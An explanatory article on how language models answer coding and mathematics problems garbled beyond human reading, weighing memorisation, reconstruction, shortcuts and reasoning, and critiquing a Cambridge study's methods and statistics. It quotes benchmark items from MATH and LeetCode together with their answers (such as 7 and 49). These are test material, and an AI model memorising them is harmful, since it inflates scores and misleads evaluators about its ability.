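# Eager pattern matching: how language models solve problems too damaged to read

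## What it means to solve an unreadable problem

Eager pattern matching is the tendency of a language model to answer a damaged or unfamiliar problem as if it were a similar, well-known one. The term comes from *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, a May 2025 paper by Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues at the University of Cambridge. Its first example is a request for Python code that begins `hJFFm two a8Gh4E se5Zuz GIJe!` and goes on in the same way for several lines. The text is a garbled version of "median of two sorted arrays", an exercise from the programming practice site LeetCode. Several models consistently recognized the exercise and solved it.

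In its clean form, LeetCode's *Median of Two Sorted Arrays* gives a program two lists of numbers, each in ascending order, with lengths m and n. The program must return the median of all the numbers combined, which is the middle value, or the average of the two middle values if the total count is even. For example, [1, 3] and [2] give 2, and [1, 2] and [3, 4] give 2.5. The exercise is hard because the running time must be O(log (m+n)), which means the number of steps may grow only as fast as the logarithm of the combined length. For two lists of a thousand numbers each, merging them and reading off the middle takes about two thousand steps, while the limit allows roughly a dozen, up to a constant factor.

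The garbled version has lost "sorted", "arrays", "median" and "return". It keeps some short words ("two", "of", "the"), the phrase "m and n", the formula with the logarithm, and parts of the limits on m and n. The noise replaced characters one for one, so "median" became the six characters `k$rJQH`. Sendyka and colleagues write that people will be unable to understand the question or write a solution, which must be true of most readers. But the unreadable text still carries quite a lot of information, and a programmer who has drilled LeetCode exercises for months might pause at the logarithm of m + n so close to the word "two".

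### How a model comes to know a test problem

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers first collect and filter an immense number of examples from across the internet, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. They then train the network on this material for weeks or months. With text, the network repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word, and after a bad prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve that prediction. Developers call this stage pre-training. In a second stage, post-training, they refine the model on narrower material, including mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

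A finished model works from its weights, with no library of documents to search. The weights hold general knowledge of language, algebra and code, and can also hold particular passages. If a text appeared often enough in training, the network predicts it best by in effect storing it, and can later reproduce it word for word.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed, usually public sets of problems with known answers. They have built some of these from exercises on LeetCode, a site where programmers prepare for job interviews. *LeetCodeDataset* (Xia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site had about 3,505 problems at the end of March 2025, with roughly 350 added each year. A typical problem has a short description, a few worked examples and some limits on the input. One problem is to find the number missing from an evenly spaced list, such as the 9 missing from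 [5, 7, 11, 13]. Graders run the submitted code on test inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Xia and colleagues collected reference solutions from public code repositories, so the answers are on the open web along with the questions.

The other relevant collection is MATH, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. It has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, with 5,000 set aside for testing. Every problem has a worked solution that ends in a boxed answer, so a program can mark the answers. In one problem, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different pairs he can choose (the answer is 7). The competitions go back decades, and many of the problems were on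 a public website before the dataset existed.

Contamination is the presence of benchmark problems or their answers in a model's training data. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, lists several forms: verbatim copies, paraphrases, the source document behind a question, and later discussions of the benchmark. It notes that these inflate scores by different mechanisms and to different degrees. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith.

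OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) concerns a benchmark of 500 real software issues from open-source projects. OpenAI probed three leading models, one of its own and two from competitors, and each could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI compares the models to students who have seen the questions and solutions before the exam, and it has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

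Such scores are misleading because people read them as estimates of the model's performance on new problems. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) directly measured the gap between the two. They trained small models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test problems. Up to about 10 copies, scores stayed near those of an uncontaminated model, but at around 100 copies they jumped to the maximum. When the team changed only the wording of the problems or only the numbers, scores fell back to the baseline, which was practically zero.

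Those models had at most 344 million weights and could not do competition mathematics, so the contrast is starker than it would be in a large model with some real ability. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a model with about 7 billion weights. Further training on a mixture that included three copies of six benchmarks brought its average score on them to 53.3 percent, compared with 42.5 percent after training on a similar amount of clean material. The higher score reflects both memorised answers and real skill, and it can't be used on its own to work out how much each contributed.

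*Excess Separability* summarises work by Magar and Schwartz, who found that a model can memorise contaminated items without this changing its answers.

One way to rule out a stored copy of a problem is to use a fresh item, meaning one published after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains nothing. Xia and colleagues relied on this when they reserved the LeetCode problems released after 1 July 2024 for testing. MATH is a fixed collection from 2021, so it offers no fresh items for comparison. Even a fresh item may closely resemble an older problem that the model has stored.

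### Ways of damaging a text

Researchers damage or disguise problems in several ways, which together go by the name of obfuscation. Applied to the phrase "return the median of the two sorted arrays", the main ones produce results like these:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Typos | retirn thr mediqn of rhe two sorred arrqys |
| Deleted words | return of the two |
| Truncation | return the med |
| Scrambled letters | rtuern the meidan of the two sroted aryras |
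| Nonsense words | frelk the dospin of the two glarmed thwips |

Each method of damaging a problem removes different information. Light typos and scrambling leave a trace of every word. Truncation keeps the opening intact but often removes the question, since many problems put it at the end. Substituting nonsense words removes vocabulary but keeps the grammar. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) used this last method in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replacing most nouns, verbs and other content words with invented ones while preserving word order and endings such as -ing and -ed. A model turned their sentence "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair".

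### Four explanations of a correct answer

In the Cambridge tests, all five models solved a LeetCode exercise from the words "Given a signed 32-bit integ". The exercise, "Reverse Integer", asks for the digits of a number in the opposite order, but nothing in the fragment hints at reversal. The obvious explanation is that the models recalled a particular problem or solution from training. A standard test for memorised benchmark items uses the same logic. If a model can restore part of a question that nobody could infer from the rest, it has probably seen the question. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applies this test to several datasets. Models can recall a text from very little of it. When Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas replaced nearly every word in the first stanza of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" with BLANK, models still identified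 the poem from the remaining "and the", "did" and "in the".

In reconstruction, by contrast, the model works out the missing text from general knowledge of language and the subject, without having seen the item. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas took a sports story on the day it appeared, so that no model could have trained on it, and turned its words into nonsense. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as "88 receptions for 884 yards", which is what the story had said. The numbers suggest American football, and knowledge of the sport supplies the nouns. But Gemini named the teams as the Giants and the Eagles, when the story was about the Steelers and the Dolphins. Reconstruction tends to recover what is typical but get the particulars wrong, whereas a stored copy would include the particulars too. The researchers make a similar point about a legal passage that may have been in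 the training data. The models recovered its argument about state and federal law, but never its example of hearing-aid labels.

A model can sometimes answer correctly without having memorized the problem or reconstructed it. It may use a shortcut, a surface cue that predicts the right answer without the problem being understood, as when the longest option in a multiple-choice test is usually correct. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* describes a test in which three leading models were asked to fill in hidden parts of the paper's own newly written questions, and suggests that a pattern in some questions may have helped the models guess the next answer option. A shortcut may also explain one of the Cambridge examples, in which deletion had reduced a MATH problem to bars, brackets, plus signs and an equals sign, and two models gave the correct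 answer, 1. The models may have defaulted to a small whole number, which will sometimes be correct.

The last explanation is ordinary reasoning from what is left of the problem. Another MATH problem in the Cambridge set breaks off after "Is f(x) = 3^(x²−3)", and one model correctly answered "even". Sendyka and colleagues list this among problems that lack the information for a legitimate solution, which seems too strict. Squaring removes the sign of x, so the surviving expression has the same value at x and at −x, which is the definition of an even function. The model did have to guess that the question was about even and odd functions and that nothing after the cut would break the symmetry, but with those guesses the answer follows from the expression.

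The explanations can combine within one answer, and more than one of them probably applies to the garbled median prompt. A program that may take only a logarithmic number of steps cannot look at every number, so the numbers must already be in some order, and the model can recover "sorted" by reasoning this way. General familiarity with programming exercises makes "arrays" a good guess for things of size m and n. The surviving text gives much less indication that the problem asks for the median rather than, say, the tenth-smallest number, so recall looks like the best candidate for that part. The correct program is the same whichever route the model took, so researchers have to look for situations in which the routes lead to different answers.

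### Two uses of one term

Sendyka and colleagues coined "eager pattern matching" to describe models solving known problems that have been obfuscated until humans can't recognise them. They also use the term when a model mistakes a readable problem for a familiar one. To test this, they wrote a problem that looks like the LeetCode exercise but asks for the separate medians of two arrays and doesn't mention sorting. All five models replied with code for the single median of two sorted arrays. The term therefore covers both correct matches, which let a model solve the obfuscated problem, and incorrect ones, which make it fail an easy question.

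The Cambridge researchers treat both as the same pull towards problems seen in training. They attribute that pull to memorisation, mainly because no model they tried could solve heavily damaged fresh problems. Their definition includes part of this explanation, since it describes models as "exploiting spurious patterns". But the behaviour can be described without assuming its cause, and a stored copy is only one possible cause. A model could also be making a sensible guess that a text almost identical to a famous exercise is that exercise with a few mistakes in it. That guess is usually right when the text is full of typos, and wrong when someone has changed the question on purpose.

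## What can be inferred from a damaged problem

Written English uses more letters than it needs, which is why people can read past typos and missing words. The mathematician Claude Shannon gave this surplus a measure in 1948 and called it redundancy. The calculation starts from entropy, the average number of bits per letter that a text would take up in the most efficient possible code. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options. If all 26 letters were equally common and followed each other at random, each would carry log2(26), or 4.7 bits. Actual letters carry less, because E turns up constantly and U nearly always follows Q. Redundancy is the shortfall as a share of the maximum:

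redundancy = 1 − (actual entropy ÷ maximum entropy)

Shannon first estimated the entropy of English at 2.3 bits per letter, a redundancy of about 50 percent, based on patterns of up to about eight letters. He had no frequency tables for longer patterns, so he relied on people's implicit knowledge of their language. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, telling them the right letter after each wrong guess. In one passage, the guesser got 89 of 129 characters right. Most misses came at the start of a word or syllable, where more continuations are possible. In another test, the guesser knew the preceding 100 letters and was right first time in 80 cases out of 100. Without any preceding letters, the best strategy is to guess a space, which is right about 18 times in 100. From the number of guesses each letter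 took, Shannon calculated an entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter and estimated the redundancy at roughly 75 percent.

Later studies have found similar figures. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) cites a 2019 online version of the guessing game that gave 1.22 bits per character for English, and reports 1.20 for Ukrainian. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026), Zhong, Sivan and colleagues used a language model in place of the human guesser on 925 Reddit stories and got a value consistent with Shannon's one bit per character.

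Shannon's guessers always had the earlier letters intact, whereas noise destroys the context along with the letters. A redundancy of 75 percent therefore doesn't mean that a reader can restore every text that has lost three letters out of four. Shannon did cite a test in which six people restored, on average, 93 percent of a phrase with half its characters deleted, but they had presumably all heard the phrase before, since it was "fact is stranger than fiction".

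### Why longer texts survive better

*Revisiting the Unicity Distance through a Channel Transmission Perspective* (2024) gives an example from code-breaking. If someone enciphers a three-letter word as XYZ, the original could be CAT or DOG, and the cipher gives no reason to prefer either. In a longer message, most candidate readings turn into gibberish somewhere, and with enough text only one sensible reading is left.

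At the same rate of damage, a long problem is easier to identify than a short one. Suppose noise deletes 80 percent of the words, and each surviving word supplies one bit of evidence about which problem it came from. A 20-word problem keeps four words, which narrow the candidates to a sixteenth, while a 100-word problem keeps 20, which narrow them to about a millionth. The evidence needed to identify a problem is fixed, but the surviving evidence grows with length. Luck also matters less in a long text, because four surviving words could easily all be "the" and "of", which is much less likely with 20.

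Accuracy fell sooner on MATH problems than on old LeetCode exercises. Sendyka and colleagues suggest length as a likely reason, since the MATH problems were on average four to six times shorter.

Evidence about one part of a text can come from far away in the text. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) had four models play Shannon's game with much more context than a person could use. With 100 characters of context, the results fell within Shannon's bounds, and the text kept getting slightly more predictable as the context grew to about 10,000 characters. When comparing different kinds of text, the researchers note that some of that predictability may come from the models' training data rather than from English itself.

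A longer problem doesn't protect every detail. If a problem names the median once and the noise destroys that word, another hundred words about input formats will help only if they relate to medians. A worked example is far more useful, because the lists [1, 3] and [2] with the answer 2 in effect restate the question.

### Weighing the candidates

A reader who wants to know which problem lies behind a damaged text has to consider how well each candidate fits what is left, and also how likely each candidate was in the first place. Bayes' rule combines the two:

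P(problem | damaged text) ∝ P(damaged text | problem) × P(problem)

The last term, P(problem), is the prior, the probability that someone would pose this problem, judged before seeing the text. P(damaged text | problem) is the likelihood, the probability that damage to this problem would produce exactly this text. The posterior, on the left, is the probability of the problem given the text, and it is proportional to (∝) the product of the other two. The full rule also divides by a number that is the same for every candidate, so a reader comparing candidates can leave it out.

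In the garbled median exercise, `k$rJQH` must stand for a six-letter word. "Median" and "middle" both fit, while "average" has seven letters and so a likelihood of zero. The reader needs the prior, or evidence from elsewhere in the text, to choose between the two that fit.

Psychologists who study language call this noisy-channel inference, an idea that *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* traces to Shannon. Good evidence suggests that people do something like it. Qian and Levy (2026), in *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, asked 99 English speakers to correct sentences such as "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed." The writer may have meant either "gifts" or "is". Several gifts for several kids is slightly more natural, which favours "gifts", but writers get the verb wrong more often than the noun,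 which favours "is". In "The rug under the chairs are handmade", both considerations favour "is". The corrections depended on both the prior and the likelihood, and the error rates people implicitly assumed were close to those other researchers had measured in speech and writing.

People can also disregard the literal meaning of a legible sentence. According to *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, several studies found that people often take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle. Researchers disagree about whether readers misunderstand the sentence or understand it and make a mistake later, during the experimental task.

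The clearest demonstration in language models involves ciphers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, gave GPT-4 sentences in which each letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Only one decoding is correct, so the prior shouldn't matter. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 percent when it was an improbable string of words. One message decoded to "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." McCoy and colleagues explain that a model with an imperfect grasp of the cipher will treat several decodings as possible and tends to produce the most probable English among them. Newer models may decode these messages without trouble, but the explanation applies wherever the evidence is incomplete. McCoy and colleagues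 claim only that a model's behaviour should resemble that of a system that computes a prior and a likelihood, not that the model literally computes them.

### How little it takes to identify a known problem

Identifying one problem among 3,000 equally likely ones takes log2(3000), or about 11.6 bits, which is roughly a dozen well-chosen yes-or-no questions. At Shannon's rate of one bit per letter, a 300-letter problem contains about 300 bits, so a reader who already knows all 3,000 problems needs only about 4 percent of that information. If 1 problem in 300 requires a running time logarithmic in m + n (the true share may be smaller), that requirement alone supplies 8.2 bits and leaves ten candidates. The word "two" may eliminate most of those.

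In practice, 11.6 bits is a bare minimum, because evidence of that strength would still fit about one of the other 2,999 problems by chance. Another seven bits would bring the risk of a false match below 1 in 100, and most of the text would still not be needed to identify the problem.

This assumes that the reader knows the list and that the problem is on it. A reader who has never seen the problem has to come up with the candidates as well as choose among them, and there are far more than 3,000 possible problems. A fragment that is enough to recall a known problem may therefore be far too little to reconstruct an unfamiliar one.

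Known problems also differ in fame, and here the prior can outweigh the evidence. Take another illustration with invented numbers. A famous problem is 10,000 times likelier beforehand than a new variant of it, and the surviving fragments fit the variant 100 times better. Multiplying the odds gives

10,000/1 × 1/100 = 100/1

so the famous problem still wins by 100 to 1. To overturn that prior, the fragments would have to fit the variant more than 10,000 times better. An intact sentence asking for something different can easily do so, but a few scraps of words usually can't. A sensible reader would therefore answer the famous problem when the damage is heavy and the variant when the text is clear.

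Sendyka and colleagues ran a test that closely resembles this calculation. They wrote a new problem in which two sorted arrays are joined into one, and the solver must find which of the two has more elements. All five models solved the clean version. After obfuscation, three models mistook it for the median exercise, two gave unrelated answers, and none found the real question. The researchers conclude that the models' success on garbled exercises comes more from matching them to familiar problems than from correcting errors.

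That conclusion doesn't follow, because even a flawless error-corrector who knew the median exercise would make the same mistake if that exercise was sufficiently more likely than the alternatives to begin with. The experiment does show that the models favour familiar problems, and that this can lead them to a wrong answer. All five models also got the readable problem about two separate medians wrong, which is harder to excuse because the words asking for the medians were intact. But its text contained an unfinished sentence about running time, which makes it more plausible to read the problem as a botched copy of the famous exercise.

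### When the fragments cannot decide

Sometimes two problems differ only in the words that the damage destroyed. The damaged text is then equally likely under both, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds, and no reader can tell from the text alone which was the original. A reader who answers correctly more often than chance must be using knowledge from outside the text.

A reader can sometimes fill in a damaged problem without having seen it before. Suppose a question breaks off after "A train covers 120 kilometres in 2 hours. Find its". Someone who has studied school physics will guess "average speed" and answer 60 kilometres per hour, because they know what such problems usually ask. But if only the distance is missing, the reader can't work out from school physics whether the train covered 120 kilometres or 150. If 50 distances are equally plausible, a reader with only general knowledge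 will be right about 2 percent of the time, so a model that reliably answers 60 has almost certainly seen the question.

The instruction to reverse the digits in "Reverse Integer" is harder to infer than the missing "average speed" and more like the missing distance, because a programmer can do countless things with a signed 32-bit integer. But someone who has read a thousand programming exercises might still guess it without remembering any one exercise that asks for it, because reversing digits is a common beginner's task.

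### The argument from human illegibility

Sendyka and colleagues argue that models which solve tasks "obfuscated beyond recognition and missing key details" must be using memorisation and eager pattern matching instead of genuine reasoning. Their argument is that if people can't read the text, it doesn't contain enough information for a legitimate solution, so the model must have memorised the problem and therefore didn't reason. The comparison with fresh problems is separate and better evidence, and it doesn't depend on whether people can read the text. The argument from illegibility is weaker, but most people will find it intuitive when they look at the examples.

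People may be able to read the text after all. The Cambridge team asked four researchers how much they thought they could understand, but didn't have them attempt the problems. Such first impressions can be badly wrong, because people can decipher much more in a night than they can read at a glance. *N-Ciphered Texts* (Knuth, 1987) describes a typeface that Knuth designed to obscure every letter so that he could study the effect of spacing. Some of his students found a sample and spent the whole night working out the words. To his great surprise, they reconstructed what he calls a highly complicated and abstruse text. Shannon's guessers also had a dictionary and frequency tables in some of the tests.

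A text that people can't decipher may still contain enough information for a better-informed reader. Most people would find the sports story that Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas turned into nonsense words very hard to read, yet Gemini recovered its gist. The right comparison is with a reader who has all of the model's general knowledge but has never seen the problem. No such person exists, but the model is in that position when it is given a fresh problem, so fresh problems are a better standard than human legibility.

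Human readers are also a poor standard if they don't know the problem, because the comparison then gives the model an advantage. A person who knows an exercise well could recognise it from scraps, as the readers of "fact is stranger than fiction" probably did. The Cambridge researchers list memorisation among their reasons for not giving people the same tests as the models, presumably because anyone who had seen one version of a problem would remember it when the next one came up. People also recognise damaged texts from memory, so doing so is hardly a sign that a reader can't reason.

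Even if a model recalls a problem from a damaged prompt, it may still need to reason to solve it. A student who hears "question 12 from last year's paper" may remember the question perfectly and still have to work out the answer. A dozen or so bits are enough to identify the median exercise, but a correct program is much longer than that. The rest has to come from the model's weights, either as a stored solution or as the skill to write a new one, and we can't tell which from either the garbled prompt or the clean one.

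Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas argue that pattern matching is part of intelligence, not an alternative to it. That seems right, since a mathematician who sees that a new problem has the same structure as an old one has done something intelligent. But this doesn't make a test score good evidence that a model can solve new problems, because a model can combine excellent pattern matching with a stored answer and still fail the next one.

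### A good guess and a bad measurement

If someone pastes in a LeetCode exercise from a bad scan, they almost certainly want the solution to that exercise. The best response is to recognise the exercise and solve it, which is a good use of a prior. A model that treated the text as an unknown problem would be useless to them.

An examiner wants to know how well the model would do on new problems, which an answer from a stored copy can't show. A program that the model writes from such a copy in response to garbled text is therefore a faulty measure of its ability, even though it helps the user.

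The two situations also call for different priors. Among ordinary users, new variants of the median exercise may well be 10,000 times rarer than the original. In a test where half the items are variants, the prior odds are even, and the fragments from the earlier illustration would favour the variant by 100 to 1. Qian and Levy note that people adjust to the overall rate of errors in an experiment. A model that gets a single prompt with no hint that it is part of a test has no such rate to adjust to, so its wrong answer to a garbled variant may reflect a reasonable guess that an ordinary user is asking. This justification is much weaker when the variant is fully legible.

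### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations differ most in what they predict for new problems and for known problems with altered numbers or an altered question. Each cell describes what a model should do with a damaged version of the problem if that explanation alone accounted for its behavior.

| Explanation | Old items | Fresh items | Altered items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Correct even after heavy damage, including arbitrary details that nobody could infer | Fails, or answers a similar old problem | Gives the answer to the original |
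| Reconstruction | Restores what is typical and loses arbitrary details, so accuracy falls steadily with damage | Same decline as on old items | Correct if the change is still legible, otherwise answers the usual version |
| Shortcut | Correct while the cue survives, even without the question | Same, if the new items contain the cue | Follows the cue, whether or not it still leads to the right answer |
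| Reasoning from what is left | Correct when the surviving text settles the answer | Same as on old items | Correct if the change is still legible |

Comparing old and fresh items works only if the items in both sets are equally long and hard. They should also be equally typical, which is difficult to arrange because later authors imitate famous problems. A famous problem is therefore often the most typical of its kind, and a model could reconstruct it more easily than a fresh one without having stored it.

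An altered problem can help identify recall only if the changed part is still readable after the damage. If noise destroys that part, a model that gives the original answer may be recalling the original problem or making the most reasonable guess available. If the change is readable and the model still gives the original answer, recall is the leading explanation, because a model that reconstructed the problem or reasoned through it would be expected to answer differently. A surface cue carried over from the original could still produce the same mistake.

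## The Cambridge experiment on noisy coding and mathematics problems

Sendyka and colleagues compared how five models handled 20 old and 20 new LeetCode exercises as the damage increased step by step. They also included 20 MATH problems to test whether the models would behave the same way outside programming.

The old exercises are the first 20 in NyanDoggo's *leetcode*, a file of more than a thousand exercises on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. The file seems to follow LeetCode's numbering, because the old exercises that the researchers name are numbers 4, 7 and 11 on LeetCode. If so, these 20 are the first that most people see when they start practising there, and many online tutorials solve them. The new exercises were the 20 most recent at the time, all from March 2025. The mathematics problems are the first 20 in a public copy of the MATH dataset.

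The researchers damaged the texts with typos, random word deletions and truncation. For each method, they made ten versions of every problem, at obfuscation rates rising to 1.0. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. All five models came out before March 2025, so they are very unlikely to have been trained on the new exercises.

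Each model received the damaged text with a short instruction to write Python code or, for MATH, to reason and mark a final answer. If a reply was in the wrong format, the researchers asked again up to three times and then counted the answer as wrong. They presumably also asked again when a model said it couldn't read the text, which may have encouraged guessing.

The researchers graded each program by running it on the exercise's worked examples, usually two or three, and it had to get all of them right. A MATH answer had to match the reference answer exactly, apart from minor formatting. The prompts printed in the paper contain the exercise's description and input limits, but not the worked examples. According to *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026), the description, limits, examples and format notes in such problems carry overlapping information. Without the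 examples, a model therefore had one less way to work out what the question was.

### How accuracy fell

On clean text, the models averaged 61 percent on the old exercises, 33 percent on the new ones and 61 percent on MATH. At a noise rate of 0.3, accuracy fell from its clean level by 5 percent on the old exercises and 49 percent on the new ones. At rates above 0.7, the models made 900 attempts at each LeetCode set and succeeded in 122 (13.6 percent) on the old exercises and none on the new ones. They solved some old exercises even at a rate of 1.0.

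To compare sets with different clean scores, Sendyka and colleagues divided the accuracy at each rate by the accuracy on clean text. The resulting decay curve starts at 1 and falls towards 0. They summarised it in four ways:

| Measure | Old LeetCode | New LeetCode | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which half of clean accuracy is gone | 0.70 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.06 | 0.19 ± 0.03 |
| Rate at which all of it is gone | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
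| Slope of a straight line fitted to the curve | −0.98 ± 0.05 | −1.42 ± 0.14 | −0.73 ± 0.06 |
| Average over all rates | 0.67 ± 0.04 | 0.34 ± 0.04 | 0.33 ± 0.03 |

Sendyka and colleagues call the last measure the average decay, but it must be the average share of accuracy that the models kept, since it is highest for the set that lost the least accuracy. Two values in the second row are 1.00, the end of the scale, because the models were still solving some old exercises and MATH problems at that point.

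The researchers' preferred measure, the 50% decay point, separates the two LeetCode sets well but describes MATH poorly. Accuracy on MATH fell steeply under light damage and then levelled off, so MATH has both the earliest 50% decay point and the gentlest slope.

All five models lost accuracy sooner on the new exercises than on the old ones:

| Model | Clean accuracy, old | Clean accuracy, new | 50% decay point, old | 50% decay point, new |
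|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.79 ± 0.10 | 0.46 ± 0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.73 ± 0.13 | 0.35 ± 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.60 ± 0.08 | 0.22 ± 0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 ± 0.17 | 0.29 ± 0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.57 ± 0.12 | 0.26 ± 0.15 |

For Claude, the two ranges overlap slightly. It solved only about four of the new exercises on clean text, so one more success or failure would shift its curve a lot.

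### Why the two LeetCode sets matter most

The old and new exercises come from the same site and have much the same format, but they are about ten years apart. A model using only general knowledge should repair both about equally well, so Sendyka and colleagues attribute the large difference in performance to memorisation. They propose measuring such differences to detect contamination.

MATH has no fresh problems, so it can't support the same argument. Sendyka and colleagues argue that the correct answers at the highest noise rates show that the training data included MATH problems. But some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, and nobody knows how many.

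The human baseline doesn't fill this gap. The four researchers who judged the damaged texts had strong coding and mathematics skills and saw randomly selected examples. None of them thought any LeetCode exercise was solvable at a rate above 0.5. For MATH, the highest rate at which any of them expected to understand some problems was 0.4. Sendyka and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates aren't directly comparable with the models' scores, although they plot the two together for MATH.

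The models' results on the new exercises also suggest that damaged text remains solvable at higher rates than the human estimates indicated. All four people had given up at a rate of 0.5, but the models still solved a few new exercises beyond that and failed completely only at about 0.7. A stored copy can't explain those successes. Sendyka and colleagues state in their abstract that eager pattern matching did not occur on tasks from after the models' cutoffs. By the standard of human legibility, it did occur on those tasks, up to a rate of roughly 0.7.

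### Exercises solved from fragments

"Reverse Integer" is probably the study's best example of recall. The surviving text, "Given a signed 32-bit integ", is 27 characters long, about a tenth of the exercise. Five models made the same guess about the rest, which is hard to explain unless that opening is strongly associated with that exercise.

Another old exercise, "Container With Most Water", gives the heights of a row of vertical lines. The solver must choose the two lines that would hold the most water between them. Deletion reduced the text to `Are given height. vertical lines (,)(,[]). Find -, contains. can. that not container.` Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini solved it. The fragment lacks the words "water" and "most", so the instruction to maximise the water is missing. But few programming exercises mention both vertical lines and a container, so anyone who had done this one would probably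 recognise it.

One of the MATH examples is quite different. Typos turned an equation into a string whose right-hand side reads `sar5 [3] {1 + \ s@rf {x} }`, and DeepSeek and Gemini answered 49. The original uses LaTeX, a notation for typing mathematics in which `\sqrt` produces a square root and `\sqrt[3]` a cube root. The numbers, brackets and plus signs all survived. The damage affected only the word "Solve" and the five copies of "sqrt", and each garbled copy still has at least one of its letters in place. A person who knows LaTeX can restore the equation:

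√(1 + √(2 + √x)) = ∛(1 + √x)

If x is 49, its square root is 7. The left side becomes √(1 + √9), which is √4, or 2. The right side is the cube root of 8, also 2. Sendyka and colleagues also list this problem as lacking the necessary information, but the damaged text still contains the whole problem. The models may still have remembered the answer, though the damage didn't make that necessary.

### What a rate of 1.0 leaves of a text

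Even at a rate of 1.0, the typos leave some words intact. The researchers made them with nlpaug, an open-source library for altering text. By default, its typing-error tool never changes a word of fewer than four characters. The garbled median exercise fits that rule, since every word of four or more letters has changed and the shorter ones are intact.

The tool also changes at most ten characters in any word unless the user raises the limit. It turned "respectively" into `%FE)2Xt(G#Oy`, changing ten of the twelve letters. Sendyka and colleagues don't give the rate for this example, but it looks like the most damage the tool can do to a single word at the default limit.

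Even the garbled words contain clues, because the tool replaces each letter with a character from a neighbouring key. In `k$rJQH`, the first three characters are just above M, E and D on the keyboard, and the rest match "median" in the same way. "Middle" is also six letters long, but it doesn't fit because I is nowhere near the dollar sign. By a rough count, 15,000 of the 309 million possible six-letter strings could have produced this garble, and "median" is probably the only common English word among them.

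This weakens the median exercise as an example of recall, because a reader who knew how the tool worked could decode the key word without ever having seen LeetCode. But nobody has shown that the models used the keyboard this way, and the same kind of clue in the new exercises didn't keep them from failing at the highest rates.

Deletion behaves differently. In the printed examples, punctuation survives when the words around it are gone, because nlpaug skips it. But nlpaug still counts punctuation when it calculates how many words to remove. If a third of the items in a text are punctuation marks, a rate of about 0.67 removes every word, and higher rates change nothing. MATH problems are full of symbols, so at the same rate they may have lost a larger share of their words and numbers than LeetCode exercises did. That would be another reason, besides their shorter length, for the early drop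 in accuracy.

nlpaug also limits deletion to ten words by default. The "Container With Most Water" fragment has lost far more than that, so the researchers must have raised the limit. They wrote the truncation function themselves and describe it only as removing text beyond a given point. If a rate of 1.0 removed everything, a third of the attempts at that rate had no problem to solve, and the successes there must have come from typos or deletion. The same rate therefore stands for very different amounts of lost information, and an average over the three methods hides this.

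The exercise's code template could have been an even bigger clue. LeetCode gives solvers the name of the function they must write, which for the median exercise is `findMedianSortedArrays`. A model given this name would hardly need the text. None of the printed prompts contains a template, and Sendyka and colleagues don't mention giving the models one or explain how their grader identified the function to call. If the models had been given function names, they would probably have worked out at least one of the simpler new exercises, so their complete failure above 0.7 is some evidence that the names were hidden.

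### How certain the figures are

Sendyka and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by parametric resampling. For each model and rate, they treated the number of correct answers as a draw from a binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p, and they set p to the observed accuracy. They then repeatedly drew new results from these distributions, rebuilt the decay curve and recalculated the measure. The spread of the recalculated values gives the ± figures.

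The standard deviation of an accuracy estimated in this way is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For an accuracy of 0.50 on 20 problems, the standard error is 0.11 and a 95 percent interval is about ± 0.22. Sendyka and colleagues report ± 0.12 for Claude's clean score of 0.50 on the old exercises, but they don't state the confidence level. Their figure fits one standard error for 20 responses, or roughly a 95 percent interval if they counted 60 responses, 20 for each kind of damage. Readers who take it for a 95 percent interval on 20 problems will think the result is nearly twice as precise as it is.

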